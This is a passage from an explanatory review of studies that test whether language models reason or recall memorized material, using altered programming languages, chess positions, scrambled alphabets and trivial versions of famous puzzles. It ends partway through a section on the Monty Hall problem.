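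Gemini's success did not extend to long programs. On machine-generated programs with a median of 794 lines, it scored 69% under the usual meanings and 39% under the swapped ones, or 26% with the other style of rules. The gap was 7 to 9 points on programs of about 106 lines that a language model had translated from C++. The generated programs are far longer and have many more branches, but both groups take about as many steps to run, with medians of 180 and 190, so the number of steps can't explain the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and later models may have narrowed this gap as well.

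Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, gave openly available models a simpler task, asking only whether a program runs or stops with an error, and which rule it breaks. On short programs, the median drop was 32 points with new symbols and 19 with swapped meanings, which seems to be the opposite of the result on the harder task.

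The difference probably comes from what the swap changes. Valid programs and five kinds of error each make up a sixth of the test. Four of the errors look the same after the swap, including a `break` outside a loop and the use of an undeclared variable. Only division by zero changes, because the swap exchanges multiplication and division. A model that ignored the swap could still get about five-sixths of the items right, or 83%.

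The three best models scored between 71% and 81% on the swapped version, compared with 97% to 99% under the usual meanings. A model that ignored the swap would score roughly 71% to 81% too. Marinov and colleagues also report that accuracy fell particularly on division by zero, which is consistent with models ignoring the swap. New symbols, by contrast, affect every kind of item, so a weak model loses more accuracy. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, the strongest of the group, lost only 1 to 10 points with new symbols but 22 to 27 with swapped ones, so the old meanings were again the greater obstacle for a model that could follow the rules.

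### Chess from unfamiliar positions

Chess players use random starting positions to counter memorized openings. According to *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025), the Dutch chess enthusiast Philip Julius van Zuylen van Nijevelt proposed the idea in 1792. The modern form, Chess960, has 960 starting positions, including the one Wu and colleagues used, in which knights and bishops are swapped.

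Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, went further than shuffling the back row. They asked models for the best move in 500 well-known opening positions, 500 positions reached by ten random moves on each side, and 500 boards with pieces placed at random. The pieces move as usual, so these are not variants in the strict sense and have no default answer. They test whether a model's ability to follow the rules depends on seeing a familiar board.

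With little or no reasoning, the models proposed illegal moves far more often in scattered positions than in well-known ones. Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 0.2% to 51.6%, and Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 2.2% to 72.0%. Nearly half of Claude's illegal moves were replies in invalid notation, but the pattern also held in a second notation. Part of the rise may be due to harder positions, because a scattered board probably puts the king in check more often, which makes more moves illegal.

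GPT-5 did much better on scattered boards when it reasoned more. Pleiss and colleagues scored each move by how much it worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as 1,000. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's average loss on these boards was 299, so at most 30% of its replies could have been illegal, compared with 70% or more at minimal reasoning. But its average loss in well-known positions was only 12, so it still played much worse on scattered boards.

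### Games with disguised or modified rules

*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) had models play tic-tac-toe under several disguises. The mildest kept the rules but replaced X and O with B and W and didn't name the game in the prompt. Play stayed much the same overall, and the models often worked out which game it was. They could then use whatever they remembered about it, so this result shows that they can recognize a disguised game but not that they can play it without relying on memory.

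Models have more trouble when the rules change. In the card game SET, three cards form a set if each attribute, such as colour, is either the same on all three or different on all three. Wu and colleagues changed the rule only for the number of shapes, so that exactly two of the three cards had to have the same number. Given two cards of a set, GPT-4 found the third every time under the normal rules. Under the changed rule, it succeeded 21% of the time, or 61% with step-by-step prompting.

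In the puzzle game Baba Is You, players change the rules during play by pushing words around the board. A model therefore has to give up rules that applied a few moves earlier, as well as rules it learned from training text. *Baba is LLM* (van Wetten, Plaat and van Duijn, 2025) found that GPT-4o did better than smaller models, but that rule changes were difficult even for GPT-4o and for models trained on the game. These results may not hold for later models.

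Testers also have to include cases where the new rule changes the best choice. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some points, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) changes the rule so that refusing earns 40 points. A player should now refuse an offer of 30 but still accept 50. If the same model plays both sides and always offers 50, accepting is right under both rules, so the game can't show whether the model has adapted. The researchers therefore also present fixed offers from 10 to 50 points, and ask separately whether the model can name the game.

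### What tools would change

In the recent tests of altered languages and chess positions, models had to answer in text, without an interpreter or chess engine. *Game Arena* (2026), which runs chess matches between models, also doesn't give models a list of legal moves, though it allows up to three retries after an illegal move. These results therefore don't directly apply to systems that can run code.

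With code, a model would not need to carry in nines to add in base 9. Python's `int("27", 9)` returns 25, and the rest is ordinary addition and a conversion back to base 9. But the model still has to account for the base when it writes the code. If it overlooks the base and writes `27 + 62`, Python will return 89.

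## Does a lower score on a variant mean the model relied on memory?

GPT-4 got 98.2% of decimal sums right but only 38.6% of sums in base nine. The model could have learned decimal addition and little else, but the gap could also have other causes. The variant may be harder, it may require a skill unrelated to addition, or the model's scores may vary widely whenever a question is reworded. Researchers can't infer much about memory from the gap until they have estimated how much of it these other causes explain.

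### When the variant is harder

Wu and colleagues tried to make their variants as hard as the originals, but they concede that this isn't always possible and that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. For example, base 11 has one more digit symbol than base ten, and sums in base nine have more digits on average.

In the addition task, the base-nine set was somewhat harder than the decimal set because it required more carrying. Every base-nine sum needs a carry, since the set leaves out sums with the same answer in both bases, while about 24% of decimal sums need none. Length makes almost no difference, as 60% of all pairs of two-digit numbers have a three-digit sum in base ten and 61% do in base nine. GPT-4 missed only 1.8% of the decimal sums. Even if all of those errors were on sums with a carry, it would have got about 97.6% of such sums right, compared with 98.2% overall.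 The extra carries therefore explain less than one point of the 60-point gap between the two sets.

This matches the two sets of sums but not the two kinds of carrying. Carrying at nine may be harder than carrying at ten for a model trained on few examples of it, and that difficulty is hard to separate from unfamiliarity.

Another of the 11 tasks shows the same problem more clearly. The model had to name a particular note of a famous melody, either in its usual key or in a different one. In C major, "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" begins C C G G A A G, so the seventh note is G. In D major, it is A. A model that has stored the tune as steps of the scale (1 1 5 5 6 6 5) can name the fifth note of D major directly, so the new key is no harder. A model that has stored the notes themselves has to recall the G and then raise it by a tone. If it recalls correctly 95% of the time and raises correctly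 80% of the time, it will get only 76% of the notes right in the new key, without ever answering in the old key.

Wu and colleagues say their test may underestimate models for this reason. They also note that using the two-step method may itself be a sign of overfitting to the usual key, although musicians often use it too. So the difficulty of a variant depends partly on how the solver solves the original task.

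### The dispute over scrambled alphabets

Douglas Hofstadter introduced letter-string puzzles as a simple setting for studying analogy. The solver sees how one string changes and makes the same change to another. If abcd changes to abce, most people change ijkl to ijkm. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), by Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, compared GPT-3 with 57 undergraduates on these puzzles. GPT-3 scored above the students' average on most types of problem. The researchers concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy without any training on the task.

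Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have met similar puzzles in its training text. They wrote new ones for a scrambled alphabet, which they printed in the prompt:

xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

Suppose bfzt changes to bfzn, and the question is what pdic should change to. In this alphabet n comes straight after t, so the rule is to replace the last letter with the next one. The letter after c is s, so the answer is pdis. A model that went back to the ordinary alphabet would answer pdid. One that took the rule to be "end with n" would answer pdin, based on a legitimate but less abstract reading of the example.

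Hodel and West also doubled the size of the step, so that xylk changes to xylb and tnjr to tnja. With both changes, GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six types of problem, while 121 undergraduates did about as well as on the originals. GPT-3 held up on the other two types, removing a repeated letter and sorting. Hodel and West point out that neither requires a letter that isn't already in the string. Their check that GPT-3 could handle the new alphabet was lenient, because they accepted 30% of its original accuracy.

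A more gradual test came from Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, and for some problems replaced the letters with symbols. They printed the alphabet in the prompt even when it was the ordinary one, so the format of the question didn't change along with the task. These were the average scores over all the alphabets:

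| Solver | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| 136 people recruited online | 75.3 |
| GPT-3 | 48.8 |
| GPT-4 | 45.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0 |

*Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) reports that the models scored about 60% with the ordinary alphabet. People's accuracy stayed roughly level as more letters changed position, while the models' accuracy fell. GPT-4 could evidently read the new alphabets, because in each one it named the next letter correctly at least 99% of the time and the previous letter at least 93% of the time.

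People's advantage was much smaller on harder puzzles. A longer study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024), added problems that need a further abstraction, such as applying a change of letters to a row of numbers. People averaged 35.8% on these and GPT-4 averaged 27.1%. A variant can't lower a score by much when the original problem is already too hard.

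### What running code changed

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that problems using the scrambled alphabet test counting as well as analogy. They argued that a solver has to work out the positions of both t and n in the list to see how they relate, and language models are known to count badly.

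They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. For the example above, the code turns bfzt into 6 7 8 9 and n into 10. It turns pdic into 21 22 23 24, and raising the last number by one gives 25, which is s. With code, GPT-4 did about as well as the 196 human participants. Without code, its accuracy was 21.7%, according to the version that Webb, Holyoak and Lu published in 2025. Asking it to think step by step helped, but it still scored well below people.

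The most useful control was to tell the code-running system not to use code. Its accuracy was then 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code rather than another feature of the system. The model also chose the conversion and found the rule itself, without being told that positions mattered. A model that does this can identify the kind of change the puzzle involves, so its low score without code is poor evidence that it can't reason by analogy.

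The experiment doesn't rule out memory as a cause of the low score. In the ordinary alphabet, GPT-4 doesn't need to count from c to d because it has seen them in that order many times. Counting becomes useful only when that memory no longer helps, so "it lacked a skill" and "it had relied on memory" may describe the same failure. People also know the alphabet by heart, but when memory doesn't help, they can count along the printed list.

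The code also changes the puzzle into one about 6 7 8 9, a sequence as familiar as abcd. Webb and colleagues accept this and reply that people often solve unfamiliar problems by recasting them in familiar terms, and that the model did so without help. That is a fair defence of the model's reasoning, but it leaves open whether the model can apply "next letter" directly to a new order of letters.

Lewis and Mitchell argue that the puzzles don't require counting. To solve the example, they say, one needs to know that s follows c, not that c is the 24th letter. In their own check, GPT-4 could nearly always name the next letter, which supports their argument for steps of one. The check doesn't cover steps of two, which made up half of the problems in the reply. Webb and colleagues found that GPT-4 could give the distance between two letters only 10.8% of the time, even when the letters were at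 most two places apart. But stating the distance between letters is a different task from finding the next one, and the two teams used different versions of GPT-4.

The human baselines also differ. Hodel and West's students did about as well on scrambled alphabets with steps of two as on the original puzzles, but the participants in the reply did clearly worse with steps of two than with steps of one. How much harder the variant is for people seems to depend on who takes the test and how.

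### Evidence that doesn't involve counting

Lewis and Mitchell also altered a puzzle that doesn't require finding a letter's place in an alphabet. The solver sees a grid of digits that follow a pattern, such as a row of 2s, a row of 5s and a row of 6s, and fills in the missing digit. In the original, the gap is always at the bottom right. Moving it to a random cell lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. GPT-4 could say where the gap was in all nine positions. Replacing the digits with symbols left GPT-4's accuracy almost unchanged, at 79.2%.

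Weakness at counting is an unlikely cause here. The human scores suggest that moving the gap doesn't make the puzzle harder in general, but it may make it harder for a language model. When the gap comes last, the answer is the next item in the text, which is what these models learn to predict. When it comes earlier, the model has to go back and fill in a missing item. The lower score is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 depended on the usual layout, but it doesn't show that the model had memorized such grids. Webb and colleagues had designed the grids from scratch so that they would not resemble anything online.

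The GPT models did worst with the symbol alphabets. A model that mainly falls back on what it knows should do worse with familiar letters in a new order than with symbols, by the same reasoning as for the altered programming languages. The result suggests that these models had a skill that worked best on familiar material, and that substitution was not the main cause of the drop in scores. The comparison is rough, because there were only 40 symbol problems, all of two types.

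### The transparent bag

A similar argument took place over stories about false beliefs, which psychologists use to test whether children understand that other people can be mistaken. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate. The psychologist Michal Kosinski reported in early 2023 that GPT-3.5 could solve most such stories. Tomer Ullman, in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), then made the bag transparent. Sam could now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed the bag was full of chocolate. It gave the same answer when Sam couldn't read the label.

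These replies match the default answer, which makes them stronger evidence of substitution than a fall in accuracy would be. But Ullman altered only a handful of stories. Kosinski's later test, published in 2024, used 40 tasks. To solve a task, a model had to answer correctly on a false-belief story, three close variations in which the character isn't mistaken, and reversed versions of all four. The test is in effect a large contrast set, and a model that always predicts a false belief would solve none of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 75% of them.

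In 2024, Zhiqiang Pi and colleagues edited the transparent-bag story in small steps and concluded that models often fail to infer that a person who sees a transparent container will recognize what is in it. The original story doesn't require that inference, so a model that tracks beliefs well could still get the altered story wrong because it lacks this skill.

### Scores that move when the task stays the same

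A harmless edit doesn't change a problem's method or difficulty, so it shouldn't change the score either. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, tested this with a very simple family problem. It gives the number of brothers and sisters Alice has and asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is Alice's sisters plus Alice herself, so if she has three brothers and six sisters, her brother has seven sisters.

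The researchers made four versions of the problem that differed only in the numbers, none of them above seven, and ran each version 60 times with each prompt. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another. Chance can't produce a difference that large in 60 trials. The arithmetic wasn't the cause either, because the differences mostly disappeared when the researchers kept the same family but asked how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer as the original question.

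If someone had treated the easiest of the four versions as the original and the hardest as its variant, they would have found a gap of nearly 100 points even though the task had not changed. A test that uses only one famous puzzle and one altered copy runs the same risk.

In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues turned problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, into templates for producing new versions with other names and numbers. The resulting test, GSM-Symbolic, became a standard reference for the claim that models depend on the exact problems they have seen. Nezhurina and colleagues don't think it supports that claim for strong models, because GPT-4o handled the new versions well.

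Early reasoning models did better on the family problems, but the accuracy of most of them still varied with the numbers in the problem. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems but 58.8% on a version of the Alice problem about friends, where its accuracy depended heavily on the numbers. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview varied only a little.

Memorization can also affect scores on harmless edits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out a month after the Alice problem, was almost always right on it and on a copy with Bob in place of Alice, but did badly on an unpublished version that mentions both. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the published problem had leaked into the model's training data. To see whether a leak could have this effect, they trained a small Llama model on the original problem and got the same pattern of success and failure. A model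 can therefore pass a test with new names and numbers because it has learned the template, and a drop under harmless edits can mean that it had learned one particular text.

Phrasing matters too, though it is less clear how much. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) took questions that five openly available models had got wrong and had a model rewrite them in the style of similar questions that had been answered correctly. In one question, a dragon breathes fire 1,000 feet, and Polly can throw a javelin 400 feet, or three times as far if she holds a gemstone. The question asks how far outside the flames she can stand and still hit the dragon. Given the original wording, a model answered 1,200 feet, the length of the throw with the gemstone. When the sentences were simpler, the answer was 200 feet, which is correct.

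Rewording the questions raised accuracy on GSM8K by between 4.3 and 11.7 points. But the researchers asked again only where a model had failed, so the score could rise but not fall. The Llama model had failed on about 324 questions and got 103 of them right the second time. It might have got some of those right on a second attempt at the same wording, and it might have got some questions wrong after a rewrite that it had first answered correctly. The study also reports that failed questions had more complex sentences, but its measure of complexity is largely a count of the nouns, verbs, names and numbers in the question, so a question that was simply longer would also score as more complex.

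Even the order of the options can change a score. Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 and people which of two stories was the better analogy to a third. GPT-4 was right all 18 times when the correct story came first, but only 13 times out of 18 when it came second. People scored 78% in either order.

### Splitting the gap

Suppose a model gets 90% on a set of original problems, 80% after harmless edits and 55% on the variants. If $A_o$, $A_h$ and $A_v$ are the three accuracies, the default-variant gap splits into two parts:

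$$A_o - A_v = (A_o - A_h) + (A_h - A_v)$$

In this example, 10 points of the 35-point gap appear even when the task is unchanged, so the changed condition can't have caused them. The other 25 appear when the condition changes, but they may still include the effect of added difficulty. If the variant needs one more step of reasoning, researchers can add a comparable step to problems that have no famous version. If the model's score on those problems drops by 10 points, about 15 of the 25 are left to explain. This assumes that the effects are additive, which they may not be.

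Excluding default answers can narrow down the cause further. If a model gets 45 of 100 variants wrong and 30 of those errors are the default answer, its accuracy on the remaining 70 is 79%. That is almost what it scored after harmless edits, so substitution would account for nearly all of the 25-point drop. If only five of the errors are the default answer, accuracy on the remaining 95 is 58%, and extra difficulty or a missing skill becomes the better explanation.

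Small tests can't measure the two parts precisely. With 100 separate problems in each condition, the 95% confidence interval is about 0 to 20 points for the first part and about 12 to 38 for the second. Using the same problems in all three conditions usually narrows these intervals, because it removes the differences between problems.

### Controls for a sound test

In the dispute over the scrambled alphabet, both sides ran some of the controls that a sound test needs, but neither ran all of them. Such a test would include the original puzzles with harmless edits, in the same prompt format as the variants and with several versions of each. Researchers should match the original and variant puzzles on whatever they can measure, such as string length and step size. People should also solve both sets to check that the variant isn't harder for everyone, although a task that is easy for people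 may still be hard for a model.

The skill that the model might lack should be tested separately, at the level the puzzle requires. For steps of two, the test should ask which letter comes two places after c, since naming the next letter is too easy. A better option is a prompt that removes the need for the skill. If the prompt printed each letter with its position, from x1 to e26, the model would not need to count or use code. If accuracy then rose to its level with the ordinary alphabet, counting had been the obstacle. If accuracy stayed low, the wrong answers would be the most useful evidence. An answer of pdin would mean that the model had found a different rule, while pdid would mean that it was still using the ordinary alphabet despite being shown the new one.

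## Why do models fail versions of famous puzzles that are easier than the originals?

Most of these controls guard against the possibility that the variant is harder than the original. Another way to rule that out is to make the variant easier. If a model solves a puzzle that takes a clever argument but fails a version with an obvious answer, added difficulty can't be the cause. A missing skill is also unlikely, since finding an obvious answer takes little skill.

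A puzzle about chameleons shows how small the edit can be. An island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can all the chameleons end up the same colour?

They can't. When a purple and a yellow chameleon meet, the three counts change like this:

$$(p,\ y,\ m) \to (p-1,\ y-1,\ m+2)$$

The difference between $p$ and $y$ stays the same, and $m$ increases by 3 relative to each of them. The other kinds of meeting work the same way, so the difference between any two counts always leaves the same remainder when divided by 3. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two counts would both be 0, and so would their difference. One of the starting differences would therefore have to be a multiple of 3. They are 2, 2 and 4, so the chameleons can never all become one colour.

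If the 13 becomes 15, the answer changes from no to yes. Each of the 15 purple chameleons can meet one of the 15 yellow ones, and after that all 47 are maroon. Finding this solution doesn't require remainders.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) gave the easy version to several models in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered no. It used remainders, as in the original solution, and correctly found that the starting counts leave 0, 0 and 2. But it then gave the remainder of 47 as 1 instead of 2, and so ruled out the all-maroon ending, which its method would otherwise have allowed.

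OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes, but it used remainders too. It showed that all maroon was the only single-colour ending consistent with the remainders and concluded that the chameleons could reach it. That doesn't follow, because remainders can only rule endings out. For example, three purple chameleons alone on an island can't turn yellow, because no two of different colours can meet, but remainders don't rule that ending out. So a model can get the variant right while still following the solution to the original, and a test that marks only the final answer won't detect this.

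### An informal collection

Users were collecting puzzles like this before researchers began to measure the failure. In May 2024, a month before Gowers asked about the two chickens, the GitHub user cpldcpu started *Misguided Attention* (2024), a list of slightly altered riddles, paradoxes and thought experiments. In one, a runaway trolley is heading for five dead people, and pulling a lever would send it towards a living person. In another, the task is to measure 6 litres with a 6-litre jug and a 12-litre jug. In a third, a farmer has the usual wolf, goat and cabbage but only needs to get the goat across the river. The farmer can take it in the boat, but according to cpldcpu, every model tried gave a complicated plan for the original puzzle.

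Some items on the list are not easier than the originals. Some are impossible, such as measuring 4 litres with the same two jugs, which can only measure multiples of 6 litres. Others have no agreed answer, and cpldcpu says an altered paradox about a surprise hanging leaves room for interpretation. The comments on individual items are mostly of the form "most LLMs get this wrong", without counts. By January 2025, cpldcpu had started a scored test using part of the list and noted that models had improved steadily, especially since o1.

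### Ninety-seven trivial versions

Malek and colleagues made a larger and more careful set called Unpuzzles. They took 97 well-known puzzles from Wikipedia and other websites and wrote a trivial version of each, changing as little of the text as possible.

One of the originals begins with 100 closed lockers. The first person to walk past opens them all, the second closes every second one, the third toggles every third one, and so on up to the hundredth person. A locker is toggled once for each divisor of its number, and only square numbers have an odd number of divisors, so the ten square-numbered lockers end up open. In the trivial version, only the first two people walk past, which leaves every other locker open, or 50 in all. A Gemini model answered 10 to both versions.

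Four people marked the answers by hand, since some puzzles ask for a strategy instead of a number. They also read the replies of eight models to the trivial versions and looked for assumptions or steps that belonged to the original puzzle. The last three columns of this table count wrong answers to the 97 trivial versions:

| Model | Original puzzles (% correct) | Trivial versions (% correct) | Wrong answers | With recalled material | Old solution almost unchanged |
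|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 25 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 36 | 30 | 20 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 39 | 32 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 39 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 50 | 37 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4 | 38.1 | 60 | 52 | 36 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0 | 34.0 | 64 | 54 | 25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9 | 27.8 | 70 | 51 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 78 | 63 | 31 |
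| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 17.5 | 80 | 73 | 40 |

Every model did worse on the trivial versions, by 13 points for o3 and 62 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers didn't look for recalled material in the replies of o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which often gave only an answer. But they report that the wrong answers were usually the answers to the original puzzles.

For the other eight models, between 73% and 91% of the wrong replies contained recalled material. Without those replies, o1 got 58 of the remaining 65 trivial puzzles right (89%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 61 of 67 (91%). Both figures are close to the models' scores on the original puzzles, so recall could account for nearly all of the drop in these two models. GPT-4o still gets only 56% by this calculation, compared with 75% on the originals, so it must also have made other kinds of mistakes, or recalled material in ways the readers didn't recognize.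 The readers knew the original puzzles and could see which answers were wrong, so they may have been quicker to see recall in a wrong answer than in a right one.

In some replies, the model almost certainly answered the famous puzzle instead of the one posed. In a famous psychology problem, people read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The first is more likely, because it includes the second. In the trivial version, the description states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, and the options are that she is a bank teller or that she is active in the feminist movement, so the second is certain. o1 listed the options of the "classic form", explained why a combination of two facts can't be more likely than one of them alone, and chose the bank teller.

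Another of o1's errors came from a different puzzle. A man in the dark has 21 blue, 15 black and 17 red socks, and the original puzzle asks how many he must take to be sure of a black pair. In the worst case he takes all 38 blue and red socks before two black ones, so the answer is 40, although the published answer is 38.

The trivial version asks only for one sock per foot, so two are enough. The model answered 4, the number that guarantees two socks of the same colour. In a few cases, the model noticed the change and still kept the old approach. Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that four people and their supplies weighed 290 kg and accepted that the boat could carry 300 kg, but still gave a plan with five crossings.

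The scores need more caution, because the puzzle writers were told to check that large models still failed each trivial version, and to write another if the models solved it. Each puzzle in the set is therefore one that at least one model had already failed. A set of 97 trivial puzzles written without this check would probably produce smaller gaps. The table shows that substitution occurs in all these models, but not how often it would occur with easy puzzles in general.

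### The same trivial puzzles in disguise

A model might fail a trivial puzzle for a reason unrelated to the famous text, such as a tendency to calculate whenever a long story contains numbers. Malek and colleagues tested this with disguised versions, which keep a problem's logic but change its setting and vocabulary so that it no longer resembles the famous text. The chameleons become 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. When fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team, and the question is whether everyone can end up supporting the same one. As before, the two equal groups can pair off, which here makes everyone a Chelsea fan. If models fail the chameleon version because it resembles the original, they should do better with the football fans.

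The researchers made disguised versions of 64 trivial puzzles that have a number or a category as the answer. These were the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Original | Trivial | Trivial, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
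| Gemma 3 27B | 52 | 41 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66 | 36 | 48 |

All nine models did better when the trivial puzzles were disguised. GPT-4o gained 19 percentage points, but o3 gained only 5, or three of the 64 puzzles.

The researchers' choice of puzzles probably inflates these gains. They had o1 and a Gemini Flash model write disguised versions of puzzles that models had failed, and kept a version only if the model that wrote it could also solve it. Some of the difference would appear even if the disguise had no effect, because a model that fails a question once will sometimes get it right on another try. All nine models also attempted the same 64 puzzles, so a few unusually easy rewrites would have helped them all.

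A weak disguise would have the opposite effect. The football version still has three groups whose members change sides in pairs, and a model that knows the chameleon puzzle well might recognize it. This could be one reason o1 solved only 59% of the disguised puzzles, even though they were supposed to be obvious.

On these 64 puzzles, o3 shows no drop from the original to the trivial version, but that may be due to the marking. By the human marks in the earlier table, o3 solved 85 of the 97 originals. Even if those included all 33 puzzles outside this subset, it solved at least 52 of these 64, or 81%, but its score in this table is 73%. The gap is larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved at least 91% by the human marks but scores 72% here. The researchers picked this subset because a program could mark it, and the scores might be lower because the program was stricter than the human markers.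 It is therefore safer to compare columns within one table than to compare the two tables.

### Six variants of each puzzle

*Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) uses fewer puzzles but alters each one in several ways, giving 149 variants of 25 classics. In one, a man has to measure out 4 litres to escape, but one of his jugs already holds exactly that much, so he doesn't need to pour anything.

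The best models were reportedly nearly perfect on the originals. On the variants, o3 got 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller open-weight model, got 49.7%. It may have done better than GPT-4o because it remembered the famous solutions less well, but the comparison isn't exact because people marked the commercial models' answers and a program marked the open-weight models' answers. The 149 results are also not fully independent, because each puzzle has about six variants and a model that keeps giving one famous solution may fail all six.

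In one of the original puzzles, an ant on each corner of a triangle picks a direction at random and walks along the edge. There are eight combinations of directions, and the ants avoid a collision only in the two where they all go the same way round, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", which makes a collision impossible. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4. In one reply, the model wrote that it was reading the odd phrase as "randomly pick a direction".

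A person might do the same, assuming the writer had garbled a familiar question. This explanation is more charitable than failure to read the text, but it still depends on memory, because a reader who had never seen the original would have less reason to suspect a mistake. It also fits a phrase like this one much better than it fits the altered chameleon puzzle, where 15 is as natural a number as 13.

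Some of the variants are not easier than the originals. In one riddle, a man calls his dog from across a river, and it reaches him without using the bridge or getting wet, because the river is frozen. The variant adds that the day is hot and rainy, but it replaces one trick with another, because the accepted answer is that the dog is bald and has no fur to get wet. A model may fail this item without having recalled the frozen river, and an objection to both explanations is reasonable.

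Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also used model replies to revise the set. When a model gave an unintended but logically valid answer, they changed the wording to exclude it. They rewrote 43 open-ended variants as closed questions after trying them on the models under test. These revisions remove some unfair items, but they were based on replies from the models being tested, and it is hard to tell whether that raised or lowered the models' scores.

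To test whether instructions could prevent the errors, the researchers wrote a new prompt telling the model to read the problem twice, use no memorized solutions, assume no "standard" interpretation and check at the end that the answer fitted the question. The five open models gained between 4.7 and 10.1 percentage points. The best of them, Qwen, went from solving 49.7% of the variants to 56.4%. The gains should have been larger if these models had only needed a reminder to read carefully. Some of the remaining errors may have occurred because these were generally weak models, since all five were small.

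### When a disguise makes the puzzle harder

Disguising a trivial variant of a puzzle raised scores. If models rely on the famous text, disguising the original puzzle should lower scores, because the remembered solution is correct for the original and the disguise makes it harder to retrieve.

*Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning* (Beyer and Reed, 2025) tested this with two logic puzzles that are common online, "Einstein" and "Zebra". Both describe five houses in a row and give clues about the owners, such as that the dog owner drinks coffee. The solver fills in a grid with five rows, one for each category (pets, drinks and so on), and five columns, one for each house.

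The puzzle's logic doesn't depend on whether a clue is about dogs and coffee or any other two items. The researchers could therefore replace whole categories, such as drinks with hobbies, without changing any step of the deduction. They replaced from one to all five categories. In a separate version, they kept the categories but changed every item, so a yellow house might become azure. They scored each answer by the share of the 25 cells that were correct. A solver that put every item in the right row but ignored the clues would average 20%.

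GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini filled in nearly the whole grid correctly on the original Einstein puzzle. They did about as well as random placement when all five categories were replaced, and also when every item was swapped for another in the same category, even though changing a yellow house to an azure one doesn't make the reasoning harder. DeepSeek-R1 still did well with two categories replaced but got worse when more were replaced.

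In partly disguised puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 filled in the unchanged rows perfectly but made errors in the rows with new vocabulary. The clues tie the rows together, so a solver working from the clues can hardly finish some rows without placing many of the items in the others. This pattern of errors suggests that the model was recalling part of the published solution.

Exact wording seems to have mattered less than the items. Beyer and Reed also made a version that kept the original items but phrased all the clues uniformly. On the Zebra puzzle, most models did better on this version than on the text found online. The researchers suggest that the many passive sentences in the original made it harder to follow. The tests were small, with three attempts or three disguised versions in each condition, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

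Disguising the Einstein puzzle suggested that GPT-4o couldn't solve a five-by-five grid by deduction, which its near-perfect score on the undisguised version had hidden. On the trivial puzzles, by contrast, GPT-4o could do more than its score on the undisguised versions suggested. The familiar text raised its score when the old answer was right and lowered it when the old answer was wrong, as one would expect if the model relied on memory in both cases.

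### Monty Hall with the answer reversed

In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors. One door has a car behind it and the other two have goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the doors the contestant didn't pick to show a goat, then offers the contestant a chance to switch to the remaining door. Switching wins the car two times out of three, because the first pick is wrong two times out of three, and the car is then behind the remaining door.

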